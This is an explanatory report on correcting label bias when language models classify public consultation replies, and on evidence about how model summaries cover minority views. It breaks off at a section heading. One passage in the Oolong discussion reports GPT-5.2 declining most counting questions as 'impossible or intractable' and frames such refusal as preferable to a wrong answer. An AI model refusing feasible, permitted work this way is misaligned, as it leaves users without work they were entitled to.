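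Average accuracy over eight tasks rose by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The network learns from labelled texts and has no built-in target of equal shares, so the mix of categories in its training set matters. Tan and colleagues also found that the Qwen models tended to move away from the most recent labels, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias. A correction tuned on one model may therefore shift another model's predictions in the wrong direction.

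### What each method needs

Every method in the table requires the label scores, so none can be used directly if a commercial service returns only the written answer. Repeating the prompt and counting the answers is a poor substitute, because the answers can concentrate on the most likely label.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Hand-labelled texts | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Blank texts | None | 3 per prompt |
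| Domain-context | Random words from the collection | None | 20 per prompt |
| Batch | Average over real texts | None | None |
| Leave-one-out | The demonstrations | The demonstrations | 1 per demonstration |
| Normalised contextual | Blank texts, adjusted for label length | None | 5 per prompt |
| Class weights | Mistakes on labelled texts | A separate labelled set | 1 per labelled text |
| Surprise Calibration | Probabilities at each demonstration | A separate training set | 1 per training text |

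### The equal-shares assumption

Dividing by an estimated bias has a side effect that matters a great deal for lopsided collections. It treats the categories as equally common. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* gives the full correction, which includes the base rate:

corrected score ∝ raw score × true base rate ÷ estimated bias

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Earlier methods typically leave out the base rate, and so do the paper's own experiments, because a handful of demonstrations is too few to estimate it. This is harmless on a balanced benchmark but can give the wrong answer in a consultation. Take a collection with only two categories, 80% "support" and 20% "oppose", and one lukewarm reply:

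| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Estimated bias | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Raw score ÷ bias, rescaled | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The same with the base rates multiplied in | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Without the base rates, the correction flips the reply to "oppose". With them, "support" wins by more than it did in the raw scores.

Batch calibration is especially likely to overcorrect, because it treats a label's average score as bias, and a real majority raises that average. For example, the 125 vague "something has to change" replies came from 80 supporters and 45 opponents. An ideal model that knew this mix would give each reply a 64% chance of being supportive. Its average score for "support" across all 950 supporters and opponents would be 84%, which matches the true share. Batch calibration divides each score by the average for its label, giving 0.64/0.84 = 0.76 for "support" and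 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 for "oppose", so all 125 replies become "oppose". The totals are then 720 and 230 instead of 800 and 150, even though the model had no label bias to remove.

Restoring the base rates puts all 125 replies back under "support". More of the labels are then correct, but the majority is too large again, at 845. Adding up the probabilities instead of counting each reply's most likely label would fix the totals, since 125 × 0.64 is 80. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, which depends on the base rates the analyst put in.

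The base rates should come from a random sample labelled by hand. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports that two standard ways of estimating them without extra labels gave such unstable results that performance fell below that of the uncorrected model.

Using equal shares can still be sensible for finding objections. In a collection that is 80% support, this means treating a missed objection as four times as bad as a missed supporter. An official might well accept that weighting, provided nobody reports the resulting counts as the balance of opinion.

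### Correcting a count with known error rates

The formula for the predicted share can also run backwards. If m is the share that the model reports, r is recall, f is the false positive rate and t is the true share, then

m = rt + f(1 − t)

m − f = t(r − f)

t = (m − f) / (r − f)

The last line is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*. For the 50 consultation replies that raise another concern, a labeller with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 reported 9.25%. The correction gives

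(0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%

The correction also gives 5% for the cautious labeller, which reported 3.45%: (0.0345 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.05. It needs only the final labels, so it works with any commercial service. It doesn't show which replies are wrong, so just over half of the first labeller's list would still be false positives.

The result becomes unreliable when r is close to f, because the labels carry little information and the division magnifies every error. It can be negative if the model's share is smaller than the estimated false positive rate. With several categories, correcting each one separately may give shares that don't add up to 100%.

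For rare categories, the false positive rate needs a much more precise estimate than recall does. An error in f changes the corrected share by (1 − t)/(r − f) times as much, and an error in r by only t/(r − f) times as much. At a true share of 5%, f therefore matters 19 times as much as r. Suppose a consultation has 100,000 replies, and the analyst checks some that people have placed outside the category:

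| Checked replies from outside the category | Uncertainty in the corrected 5% share |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.8 points |
| 500 | ±2.1 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.1 points |

These are approximate 95% margins for the error in f alone. If the analyst checked 50 replies from inside the category, the error in r would add only about ±0.5 points. With 100 checked negatives, the analyst could hardly tell a concern raised in 5% of replies from one that nobody raised.

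Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally report the uncorrected share. They switch to the corrected one when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported share, or when the model's bias is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect. The 9.25% estimate needs correcting by that rule, because its false positive rate is more than half of the reported share. They also include the uncertainty in r and f in their margin of error, which an analyst who applies the formula once can easily forget to do.

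### Combining human and model labels

If the analyst has a random sample of hand-labelled replies from the same collection, the sample already gives an unbiased estimate of each share. *Prediction-powered inference* makes it more precise by using the model's labels on all the other replies. For a category's share, one version is

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the whole collection − model's share in the sample)

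Suppose people label 1,000 random replies out of 100,000 and find 81.0% support. The model labels 87.5% of the same sample "support", but only 86.0% of the whole collection, so the sample probably contains slightly too many supporters. With λ = 1, the estimate is 81.0 + (86.0 − 87.5) = 79.5%. The model's over-reporting of support cancels out because it affects both of the model's shares.

λ controls how much weight the model's labels get, and it should be small when those labels are poor. The next table covers the rare concern again, using the same 1,000 hand-labelled replies and a model whose recall is 0.90 and false positive rate is 0.05.

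| Method | Approximate 95% margin around 5% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.35 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same sample | ±1.63 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.40 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.48) | ±1.04 points |

In this case the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the model. It is more useful when the error rates come from a larger, earlier check that still applies, as in a daily survey. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ is as precise as an estimate from about 1,700 human labels, so the model saves some of the labelling work but far from all of it.

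Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested the approach with recent models, including GPT-5.2, in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. They estimated the average offensiveness rating, from one to five, that people in different age groups gave Reddit comments. The method works the same way for average ratings as for shares. The table gives averages over the age groups.

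| Method | Intervals that contained the true average | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 11.7% | Above 19 points |
| GPT-5.2, told to answer as a member of the group | 13.3% | Above 19 points |
| GPT-5.2, with examples | 53.3% | 14.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 95.0% | 3.9 points |

Using many model labels can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. Prediction-powered inference helped much less with politeness ratings, where it had an average error of 6.4 points, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.2 alone.

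Mehrotra and colleagues also tried collecting more human labels from the groups where the model erred most, then weighting them to correct for the uneven sampling. The error in the offensiveness ratings fell from 5.6 points to 5.2 for people over 50, the hardest group, but the average error across all age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. An analyst could likewise hand-label extra replies that the model labels as a rare concern, though this would make the estimates of the other shares somewhat less precise.

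### Choosing a correction

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to know, how many replies people can label, and whether the service returns label scores.

1. **Consider reading everything.** With around 1,000 replies, a sample large enough to correct a 5% category would be most of the collection.
2. **Label a random sample by hand.** Record the model's label for each reply in it as well. Set part of the sample aside for step 6.
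3. **For shares, correct the counts and leave the labels alone.** Use prediction-powered inference if the sample comes from this collection. Use the Rogan–Gladen correction if the error rates come from a larger check on comparable replies, with many checked negatives for any rare category. Neither needs label scores.
4. **For individual labels without label scores, change the prompt.** Similar labelled examples for each reply are the most promising option in the results above. People can also check the replies in whichever category the model over-uses.
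5. **For individual labels with label scores, let the number of hand labels decide.** With a few hundred, including dozens from each small category, search for class weights that suit the purpose. With only eight or more demonstrations, try leave-one-out calibration. With no labels beyond the sample in step 2, try batch calibration at partial strength. Multiply in the base rates to get the most labels right, or leave them out to find more minority replies.
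6. **Compare the result with the uncorrected labels** on the replies set aside, using recall for each category as well as the totals. Several of these corrections made some models worse, so keep the original labels unless the new ones are clearly better for the purpose.

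## How summaries treat minority opinions

Readers can't recover a view from a summary that leaves it out, whereas an analyst can correct skewed counts afterwards. Several studies report that language models cover minority opinions less well than other opinions, but the studies define "minority" in different ways, and some of the definitions have little to do with how many people hold a view.

### DeliberationBank

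*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of public opinion. It contains 3,000 opinions written by people in the United States, 300 for each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy. Five questions were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the respondent's life, and five offered two opposing answers.

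Five models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. A further 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people assigned to each. Every judge wrote their own opinion on the question, rated the summary from one to five on four qualities, and compared it with another summary. One of the qualities was representativeness, or how well the summary reflected the judge's own perspective.

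The researchers used these judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which takes one person's opinion and a summary and predicts the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models. The averages over all four qualities ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini.

A case study on minorities collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, the one about AI and one about whether US tariff policy would help or harm the country. It identified minority opinions in two ways. The first was to count everyone who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. The second was to use a program to find *outliers*, opinions whose meaning is unusual compared with the 20 most similar texts. On tariffs, the program picked the most unusual tenth of the opinions within each stance (positive, negative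 or neutral). On AI, it searched within eight topics.

| Group | Gap in representativeness, tariffs | Gap in representativeness, AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Outliers | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In all of these gaps, the outliers fall short of everyone else. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes as the outliers and the rest, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. They also looked for outliers in the original ten questions and found an average gap of 0.036.

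One step on the human raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the outlier gap is about a third of a step and the largest gap on tariffs is about two-thirds.

### Unusual opinions and minority positions

The random splits rule out group size as the cause of the gaps. But this doesn't show that the summaries favoured the majority position, because the program picked outliers separately within each stance.

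In the consultation example, the same procedure would pick 80 of the 800 supporters, 15 of the 150 opponents and 5 of the 50 people with another concern, so the outliers would have the same 80/15/5 split as everyone else. A summary that left out the opposition would lower the average score of the outliers and of everyone else by about the same amount, so the gap between the two averages would not reveal the omission.

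The people who described their own opinion as unusual are a different group. They were comparing themselves with the whole US population, not the 1,000 respondents, and people can be wrong about what others think. Someone could therefore hold the most common view in the sample and still call it unusual. The two kinds of minority barely overlapped. On tariffs, the published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 respondents belonged to both, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

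Some minority opinions deserve little space. One outlier described using AI to help ferment kombucha, and a good summary of how AI has changed 1,000 lives could reasonably leave that out.

The researchers knew each respondent's stance on tariffs, so they could have compared people who held the rarer stance with people who held the more common one, but they do not report doing so. That comparison would not have shown how much space each opinion gets, because representativeness does not measure this.

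The automatic judge is another weak point. Its scores correlated only moderately with human judgements, at about 0.48, although the best general-purpose model in the same comparison reached only about 0.20. Averaging over 1,000 opinions would remove most of the random error but not any systematic error, and the judge may give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. It also performs poorly on unfamiliar material. On two questions it had not seen in training, its correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

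The outlier gap was also nearly the same for all 18 models across the ten questions, between 0.031 and 0.040. The researchers conclude that the bias is universal. But a judge that marks down unusual texts would produce the same pattern, and would explain why a tiny model and GPT-5 did about equally badly. One way to check would be to add a sentence stating the outlier's opinion to the summary and see whether the score rises to the normal level.

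The result is best read as moderate evidence that summaries cover unusual opinions a little less well, but it does not measure majority-class skew.

### Who gets into a parliamentary summary

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B each summarised every debate. The researchers wanted to know whose contributions the summaries kept, and whether they attributed them to the right person.

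A separate model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and writes down what it contains about each speaker. The researchers then compare this reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. A speaker missing from the summary scores about zero. Three experts checked 30 of the reconstructions and found 96% of them accurate.

Ordinary scores detect omission and misattribution poorly. In an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72 and a fair paraphrase scored 0.62 when the researchers compared each with the whole debate. When they compared speaker by speaker, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. Opinion summaries present the same problem. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that summaries can suppress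 minority views while remaining similar in meaning.

A speaker's score depended most on when they spoke. The table uses the study's regression coefficients to estimate scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate. "Direct" means the model summarised the whole debate in one go. "Two-level" is the remedy the researchers recommend.

| Model | Direct: start | Middle | End | Two-level: start | Middle | End |
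|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When summarising directly, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while the two small models favoured late ones and left out many speakers in the middle. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 shows this order bias. The coefficients for GPT-5 show a mild, statistically significant preference for early speakers, but no significant dip for those in the middle.

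### Summarising each speech first

The two-level method is a form of *hierarchical summarising*, in which a model condenses small pieces before it combines them:

1. **Summarise each speech separately** under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals, and a few quotations.
2. **Combine the notes by heading**, so that one intermediate summary covers all the positions, another all the arguments, and so on.
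3. **Write the final summary** from these intermediate summaries.

This flattened the pattern in all five models, but partly by lowering scores for early speakers. Haiku's score for the start of a debate fell from 0.35 to 0.26, while its score for the middle rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. Sonnet's score for the middle rose more, from 0.18 to 0.26.

The researchers also tried a one-level version, which skips the second step and goes straight from the separate speech notes to the final summary. This made the preference for late speakers much stronger in the two small models. Phi-4's estimated score for the end of a debate rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while its score for the middle stayed at 0.08. The notes still form a list, and a model can give little weight to the middle of that list, just as it can with the middle of a debate.

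The simpler remedy of telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the order pattern in any of them. It also lowered GPT-5's scores overall, for example from about 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle. This is possibly because GPT-5 mentioned everyone but said less about each one, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

Speakers of languages other than English also tended to score lower, and hierarchical summarising did little to help. The gap appeared even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so poor translation by the summarising model can't fully explain it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the official translations, some of which passed through a third language, may have lost information, and that the similarity score may work less well for rarer languages.

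The Claude models also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and Phi-4 did the same once the two-level method had reduced its order bias. The difference came mostly from omissions rather than false claims about what speakers had said. But the researchers count a speaker who is missing from the summary as perfectly accurately represented, since the summary attributes nothing false to them. A party whose speakers are often missing will therefore look accurately reported, which makes the misattribution figures hard to interpret.

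The largest group in the Parliament was the centre-right European People's Party, so a preference for left-of-centre speakers does not favour the largest group. The study also measures how summaries treat speakers rather than views. If five people make the same objection and the summary names two of them, it omits three speakers but still includes the objection.

### Age groups in medical summaries

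*LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models keep age-related information when they summarise medical evidence, which is a different question from how they treat minority opinions but sometimes relevant to it. The study used 44 published systematic reviews, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Fourteen of the reviews covered adults, 15 covered children and 15 covered older adults. Three models read the abstracts of the studies behind each review, about 1,200 in all, and wrote a new summary. The researchers then checked how many of the age-related terms in the published review's abstract appeared in the model's summary.

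| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

Adults came last with every model. This is, if anything, the opposite of what a bias against less-studied groups would produce. One explanation is that people tend to treat adults as the default in medicine, so a summary can omit "adults" without seeming incomplete, but a summary of research on children would hardly make sense without mentioning them.

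The paper's results don't consistently support the warning in its abstract that models are more likely to invent details about under-represented populations. Qwen invented age-related terms most often for adults, Longformer did so most often for children, and GPT-4.1 nano had similar rates for all three age groups. The statistical tests compare the models within each age group, not the age groups with one another. When the prompt named the age group, Qwen's score for invented terms about children rose to 2.06, although the measure is supposed to be a proportion, which can't exceed 1.

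Each review covered a single age group, so no model had to divide a summary between a majority and a minority. The study is useful evidence that summaries can lose important details about a population, but it can't show whether a larger group crowds out a smaller one.

### Position in the input

Evidence conflicts on whether a minority view can be poorly represented in a summary because of where it appears in the input. The DeliberationBank paper lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but its experiment found none. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and averaged the representativeness scores by position. The scores fluctuated but did not consistently rise or fall with position.

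Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, likewise found no significant effect when they gave 13 open models news articles in four different orders. Their inputs were short, with about four articles each. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) shuffled each set of inputs 100 times and found that the sentiment of the summaries varied considerably, though less for GPT-4 than for most of the other models.

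Repetition may explain why order matters so much in parliamentary debates and so little in DeliberationBank. If the model skips a speech in the middle of a debate, the summary leaves out that speaker, because no other speech is a near-copy. A common opinion in the middle of 1,000 comments has near-copies at the beginning and end, so the summary can include it even if the model skips that comment.

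On this account, position effects make a model most likely to miss rare views. If a model ignored the middle 60% of a long input with comments in random order, it would miss a view held by one person 60% of the time, one held by five people about 8% of the time, and one held by 50 people almost never. An average over all comments would hardly show this, because most comments express common views. The DeliberationBank experiment therefore doesn't rule out a position effect on the rarest opinions.

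Replies to real consultations are rarely in random order. A local group may submit its 50 objections on the same afternoon, which would put them together in the file. Shuffling the replies before summarising is an easy precaution, and comparing summaries from several shuffles shows how much the order affects the result.

### Vague wording and limited length

Vague opinions contain little for a summary to include. The DeliberationBank researchers noticed that people who described their own opinion as unusual often used phrases such as "I'm not sure". This vagueness could explain some of their lower scores. It explains the outliers less easily, since many of those opinions were very specific. The study did not compare minority and majority opinions that were equally clear and detailed, which would have separated the effect of vagueness from that of rarity.

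The effect of length is harder to separate from majority-class skew, because a short summary often can't give minority opinions their exact share of space and usually gives them less. The DeliberationBank scores are consistent with some effect of this kind. Models did better on questions where opinions clustered around a few points, such as tipping, and worse on questions where opinions were scattered, such as the one about internet influencers. The prompt didn't specify a length, so this was left to the models. If limited space is the cause, the gap between the two kinds of question should shrink when the prompt asks for a summary two or three times as long.

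### Preferences for particular views

A model may over-represent a view because of its content, regardless of how many people hold it. Li and colleagues found that most of the models they tested over-represented negative product reviews. Where most reviews are positive, this reduces the majority's share of the summary. On political topics, all the language models over-represented left-leaning tweets, but most over-represented right-leaning news articles, so a single political preference can't explain both results.

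Huang, Maab and Yamagishi had models summarise equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same events, so a majority in the input could not explain any lean in the summaries. A classifier labelled between 4% and 22% of the summaries' content as centrist, when an even split would be 33%. Gemma 3 27B's summaries were 66% right-leaning, while those of the smallest Qwen2.5 model were 54% left-leaning.

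These figures depend heavily on the classifier. The article labels came from ratings of the publishers, but the summary labels came from the classifier, which used the text itself. If it rarely labels anything as centrist, it would miss most centrist articles too. Running it on the original articles would give a fairer baseline than 33%.

Models also show preferences when they write opinions themselves. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones and found the lowest agreement with labour groups. The gap was 0.07 to 0.27 when one model judged the agreement and 0.29 to 0.51 when another did. Nobody has shown that the same preference affects summaries, but an analyst with many replies from trade unions might want to check.

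Models also differ in how they group the same comments. *When Models Disagree* (2026) used 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops that accept food benefits must stock. Models with similar scores for identifying each comment's stance produced materially different themes. One model might therefore give a minority concern its own heading while another loses it in a broader theme.

### Changes in tone

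A summary can include a view and still change its tone. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Four models, all now old, summarised each text separately. Another model then classified each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral.

The classification changed in 21.86% of cases on average. Some of these changes may be classification errors, since rewording a borderline text can easily change its label. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning of the text than to the middle.

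When the models summarised product reviews, the most common change in sentiment was from positive to neutral. The share of positive texts fell by 3 to 4 percentage points with three of the models and by 19 points with Phi-3-mini. The share of negative texts also fell. Because summarising shifted both groups towards neutral, it would have made a positive majority look smaller while also softening the complaints.

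Alessa and colleagues studied single texts, so their results are not evidence about how a model divides a summary's space among many people. They do point to a risk in hierarchical summarising. If the model softens an objection when it condenses a reply, the later steps don't have the original wording and can't restore it.

### Skew before the summary begins

Some systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search program picks a few texts from the collection that resemble the user's question, and the model writes its answer from only those texts. If their mix of opinions differs from that of the whole collection, even a proportional summary of them will misrepresent the collection.

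Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, argue that ordinary search favours the majority because texts that express the dominant view cluster together. In their example, 60% of a hotel's guests are satisfied and 40% complain about noise, but the answer leaves out the complaints.

The experiments confirm that search distorts the mix of opinions, but the cause is less clear. In a collection of hotel reviews, only 40% of the search results were about the right hotel. Removing the rest cut the distortion by about 46%, so nearly half of it came from reviews of the wrong hotel. The measure also shows only how much the mix of opinions changed, not whether the majority gained or lost.

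An analyst's first check is whether the tool reads every reply. If it reads only a retrieved subset, comparing the mix of views in that subset with the mix in the whole collection will show whether retrieval introduced the skew.

### Testing for the majority's effect

To isolate majority-class skew, an experiment has to vary the mix of views while keeping everything else the same, and make each side the majority in turn. The table shows invented results for summaries of replies that either support or oppose a plan. In the last row, the model gives each supportive reply one and a half times as much space as each opposing one, whichever side is the majority.

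| Model's behaviour | Support when input is 80% support | When input is 50% | When input is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Favours whichever side is larger | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Favours support | 86% | 60% | 27% |

The last two models look almost the same on the 80% collection alone. When the mix is reversed, the first of them exaggerates the opposition, which is now the majority, while the second still exaggerates support. Vaguely worded objections would produce a pattern like the one in the last row, since they are hard to capture whether they are common or rare.

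DeliberationBank varied the number of opinions but not the mix of stances. The parliamentary study used each debate as it happened, and the medical study had only one age group in each input. The news articles were balanced (the middle column of the table), so they can reveal a preference but not an effect of being the majority. Thakur and colleagues came closer to varying the mix by giving a model different selections of reviews for the same question. A panel of models usually preferred the answers based on more proportional selections, although 97 of 156 comparisons showed no clear difference when each selection had five reviews. But the selections also differed in relevance, and the panel compared answers with one another instead of measuring each view's share of the text.

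None of the summarising models named in these studies is from 2026, so a small test on the analyst's own material may be the best evidence about a current model. The analyst could draw ten sets of 50 consultation replies at each of the three mixes, shuffle each set, and use the same prompt to request a ten-sentence summary of each. Ten sentences can be divided to match each mix exactly, which removes the rounding problem. Two people could label the resulting 30 summaries, about 300 sentences, by hand in a day.

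## Changing the prompt and the input to keep summaries in proportion

Methods for keeping a summary in proportion range in effort from adding a few words to the prompt to labelling and counting every reply before the model writes anything. The more laborious methods have mostly done better in published tests, although many of those tests used models that are now old.

### Asking for fairness

In *REFER*, Huang and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt on two datasets. For each dataset they built 900 sets of texts, each containing either 30 political tweets or eight Amazon reviews of the same product. A third of the sets were split evenly between two sides (Democratic and Republican, or positive and negative), a third were 75/25 and a third were 25/75. Each side was therefore the majority in some sets, as a test for majority-class skew requires.

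The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The plain prompt asked for a short text containing the salient information. Three other prompts added "be fair with your output", "You are an unbiased person" or "Let's think step by step" before that request. The fifth approach divided the work among several model calls.

The main measure was second-order SPD, taken here as the absolute gap between a side's share of the input and its share of the summary. Asking for fairness had almost no effect, changing the average gap by at most 0.02 across all the models, datasets and mixes, and it widened the gap more often than it narrowed it. The "unbiased person" and "step by step" prompts changed the average gap by at most 0.04.

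A more specific request may work slightly better. When Zhang and colleagues added their definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's prompt, the proportion of unfair summaries fell from 51.1% to 47.5%. But in the study of parliamentary debates, telling models to give every speaker equal attention did not help.

### Asking the model to count first

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to tell the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative before it writes. They added this instruction to each of the five prompts and compared the results.

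The main results table is confusing because, according to its caption, a plus sign marks an improvement, while the text treats lower scores as fairer. The appendix settles the question. For Llama 8B with the plain prompt, the main table gives +5.90 on reviews, and the gaps in the appendix grew at all three mixes. For GPT-3.5 it gives −4.07, and the gaps shrank at all three. A minus sign is therefore an improvement, and the caption has it backwards. (The two tables also disagree on some figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because one of them swaps the columns. The gaps given here come from the appendix.)

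These are the average gaps on reviews with the "step by step" prompt, before and after adding the instruction to count:

| Model | 75% positive | 50% positive | 25% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
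| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Counting first helped all three GPT models, but only a little compared with the gaps that remained. It made Llama 8B worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, and the tweet results support this, since Llama 70B's gap fell by 0.03 to 0.05 at every mix while Llama 8B's hardly changed. On reviews, Llama 70B did little better than Llama 8B.

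They attribute this to Llama 8B not following the instruction to count. As evidence, the paper prints one pair of summaries of the same eight reviews. Llama 70B began with "4 are positive and 4 are negative", while Llama 8B wrote only that the product had "mixed reviews". The paper doesn't report how often Llama 8B left out the counts.

The wording of the prompt may also have limited the gains. The instruction was to write a "balanced summary" that reflects the frequency of the opinions, and a model could reasonably interpret "balanced" as half and half. An analyst who wants opinions covered in proportion to their frequency should say so explicitly in the prompt.

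In the four-call version, one call drafts the summary, another counts the opinions, a third compares the draft with the counts, and a fourth revises the draft. According to the appendix, telling the drafting call to count as well narrowed the gap on reviews for every model, but the main table shows no gain on reviews for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini. Results on tweets were mixed. Given these results, there is little reason to use four calls for now.

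### Which side the summaries favoured

The gaps in the table are largest where most reviews are negative. A summary can overstate a 75% majority by at most 0.25, so GPT-4o's average gap of 0.47 must come largely from summaries that understated it. If all of its errors were understatements, negative points made up about 28% of its summaries on average instead of 75%.

The tweets show an even stronger pattern. Suppose that every summary were 85% Democratic, whatever the model had read:

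| Input | Gap if every summary were 85% Democratic | Actual gaps of the five models, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 75% Democratic | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| 50% Democratic | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| 25% Democratic | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.62 |

The close fit suggests that the measured balance of the summaries hardly depended on the balance of the tweets. Either the models heavily favoured one side, or the classifier that labelled the summaries did. Huang and colleagues developed this labelling method in their earlier study, where they trained the classifier on single tweets, which read differently from sentences in summaries. Testing the classifier on a few hundred hand-labelled summary sentences would show how much of the skew comes from the classifier.

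A second result suggests a problem with the measures. On tweets, the Binary Unfair Rate (the percentage of summaries in which at least one side gets less than 80% of its fair share) was almost always 66.67%, whichever model or prompt the researchers used. That is exactly 600 of 900 sets, so summaries of the two lopsided mixes probably always failed and those of the even mix always passed.

The scores for Second-Order Fairness support this reading. With two sides, this score is half of the shortfall of whichever side lost space. It was about 0.01 for the even sets and 0.12 to 0.13 for the lopsided ones, which means shortfalls of roughly 0.02 and 0.25. A majority that makes up 75% of the input then gets about 50% of the summary, well under the 60% it needs to pass. In the even sets, the weaker side gets about 48% and needs only 40%. (A shortfall of 0.25 could also mean that every lopsided summary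 left out the minority completely, but that is hard to believe when the even sets came out so even.)

This measure therefore put nearly every tweet summary close to half and half. A prompt could have improved the summaries considerably without changing the unfair rate. The two measures also contradict each other. For sets that were 75% Democratic, the summaries overstated the majority according to the classifier but understated it according to the other measure.

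*REFER* has the right design for detecting majority-class skew but found no consistent sign of it. It mostly tested whether counting corrects a lean towards one side.

### Whether a model can count the replies

Eight reviews are easy to count, but Huang and colleagues do not report how often the models' counts were right. A consultation with 1,000 replies is harder to count, and at 100 tokens per reply it comes to about 100,000 tokens.

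Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, tested counting at this length and beyond. They filled prompts with short texts from classification datasets, such as reviews or text messages. They then asked for the most common label across the collection or the number of texts with a given label, and also asked about particular users or changes before and after a date. The researchers chose texts that are easy to label one at a time, and removed those that two modest models both got wrong. Most models still scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

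The researchers then put the correct label next to every text, so the models only had to find the relevant texts and add them up. This raised the scores of the four models they tried by 0.8 to 10.9 points. So the models could label the texts well enough, and failed mainly at keeping track of them. In a consultation, a model that classifies every reply correctly in separate calls may still report the wrong totals when it reads them all together.

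Some models left many questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right; it otherwise described the task as impossible or intractable. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 45% of the time because it used up its output limit while reasoning. For an analyst, a refusal is better than a confident wrong count because the failure is visible.

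These scores overstate the practical problem. For numerical answers, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so a count of 145 when the truth is 150 scores only 0.24, even though an error of five replies in 1,000 would make no practical difference. It is also impossible to tell from the overall scores whether the miscounts favour the majority. None of these models is current, so newer ones may count much better.

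Bertsch and colleagues point out that a system could label each text in a separate call and add up the labels with ordinary code. They set this method aside because most people simply upload a file and ask a question. Someone responsible for a public consultation can use it, though, and has little reason to depend on the model's own count when a spreadsheet can add 1,000 labels without error.

### Supplying the counts

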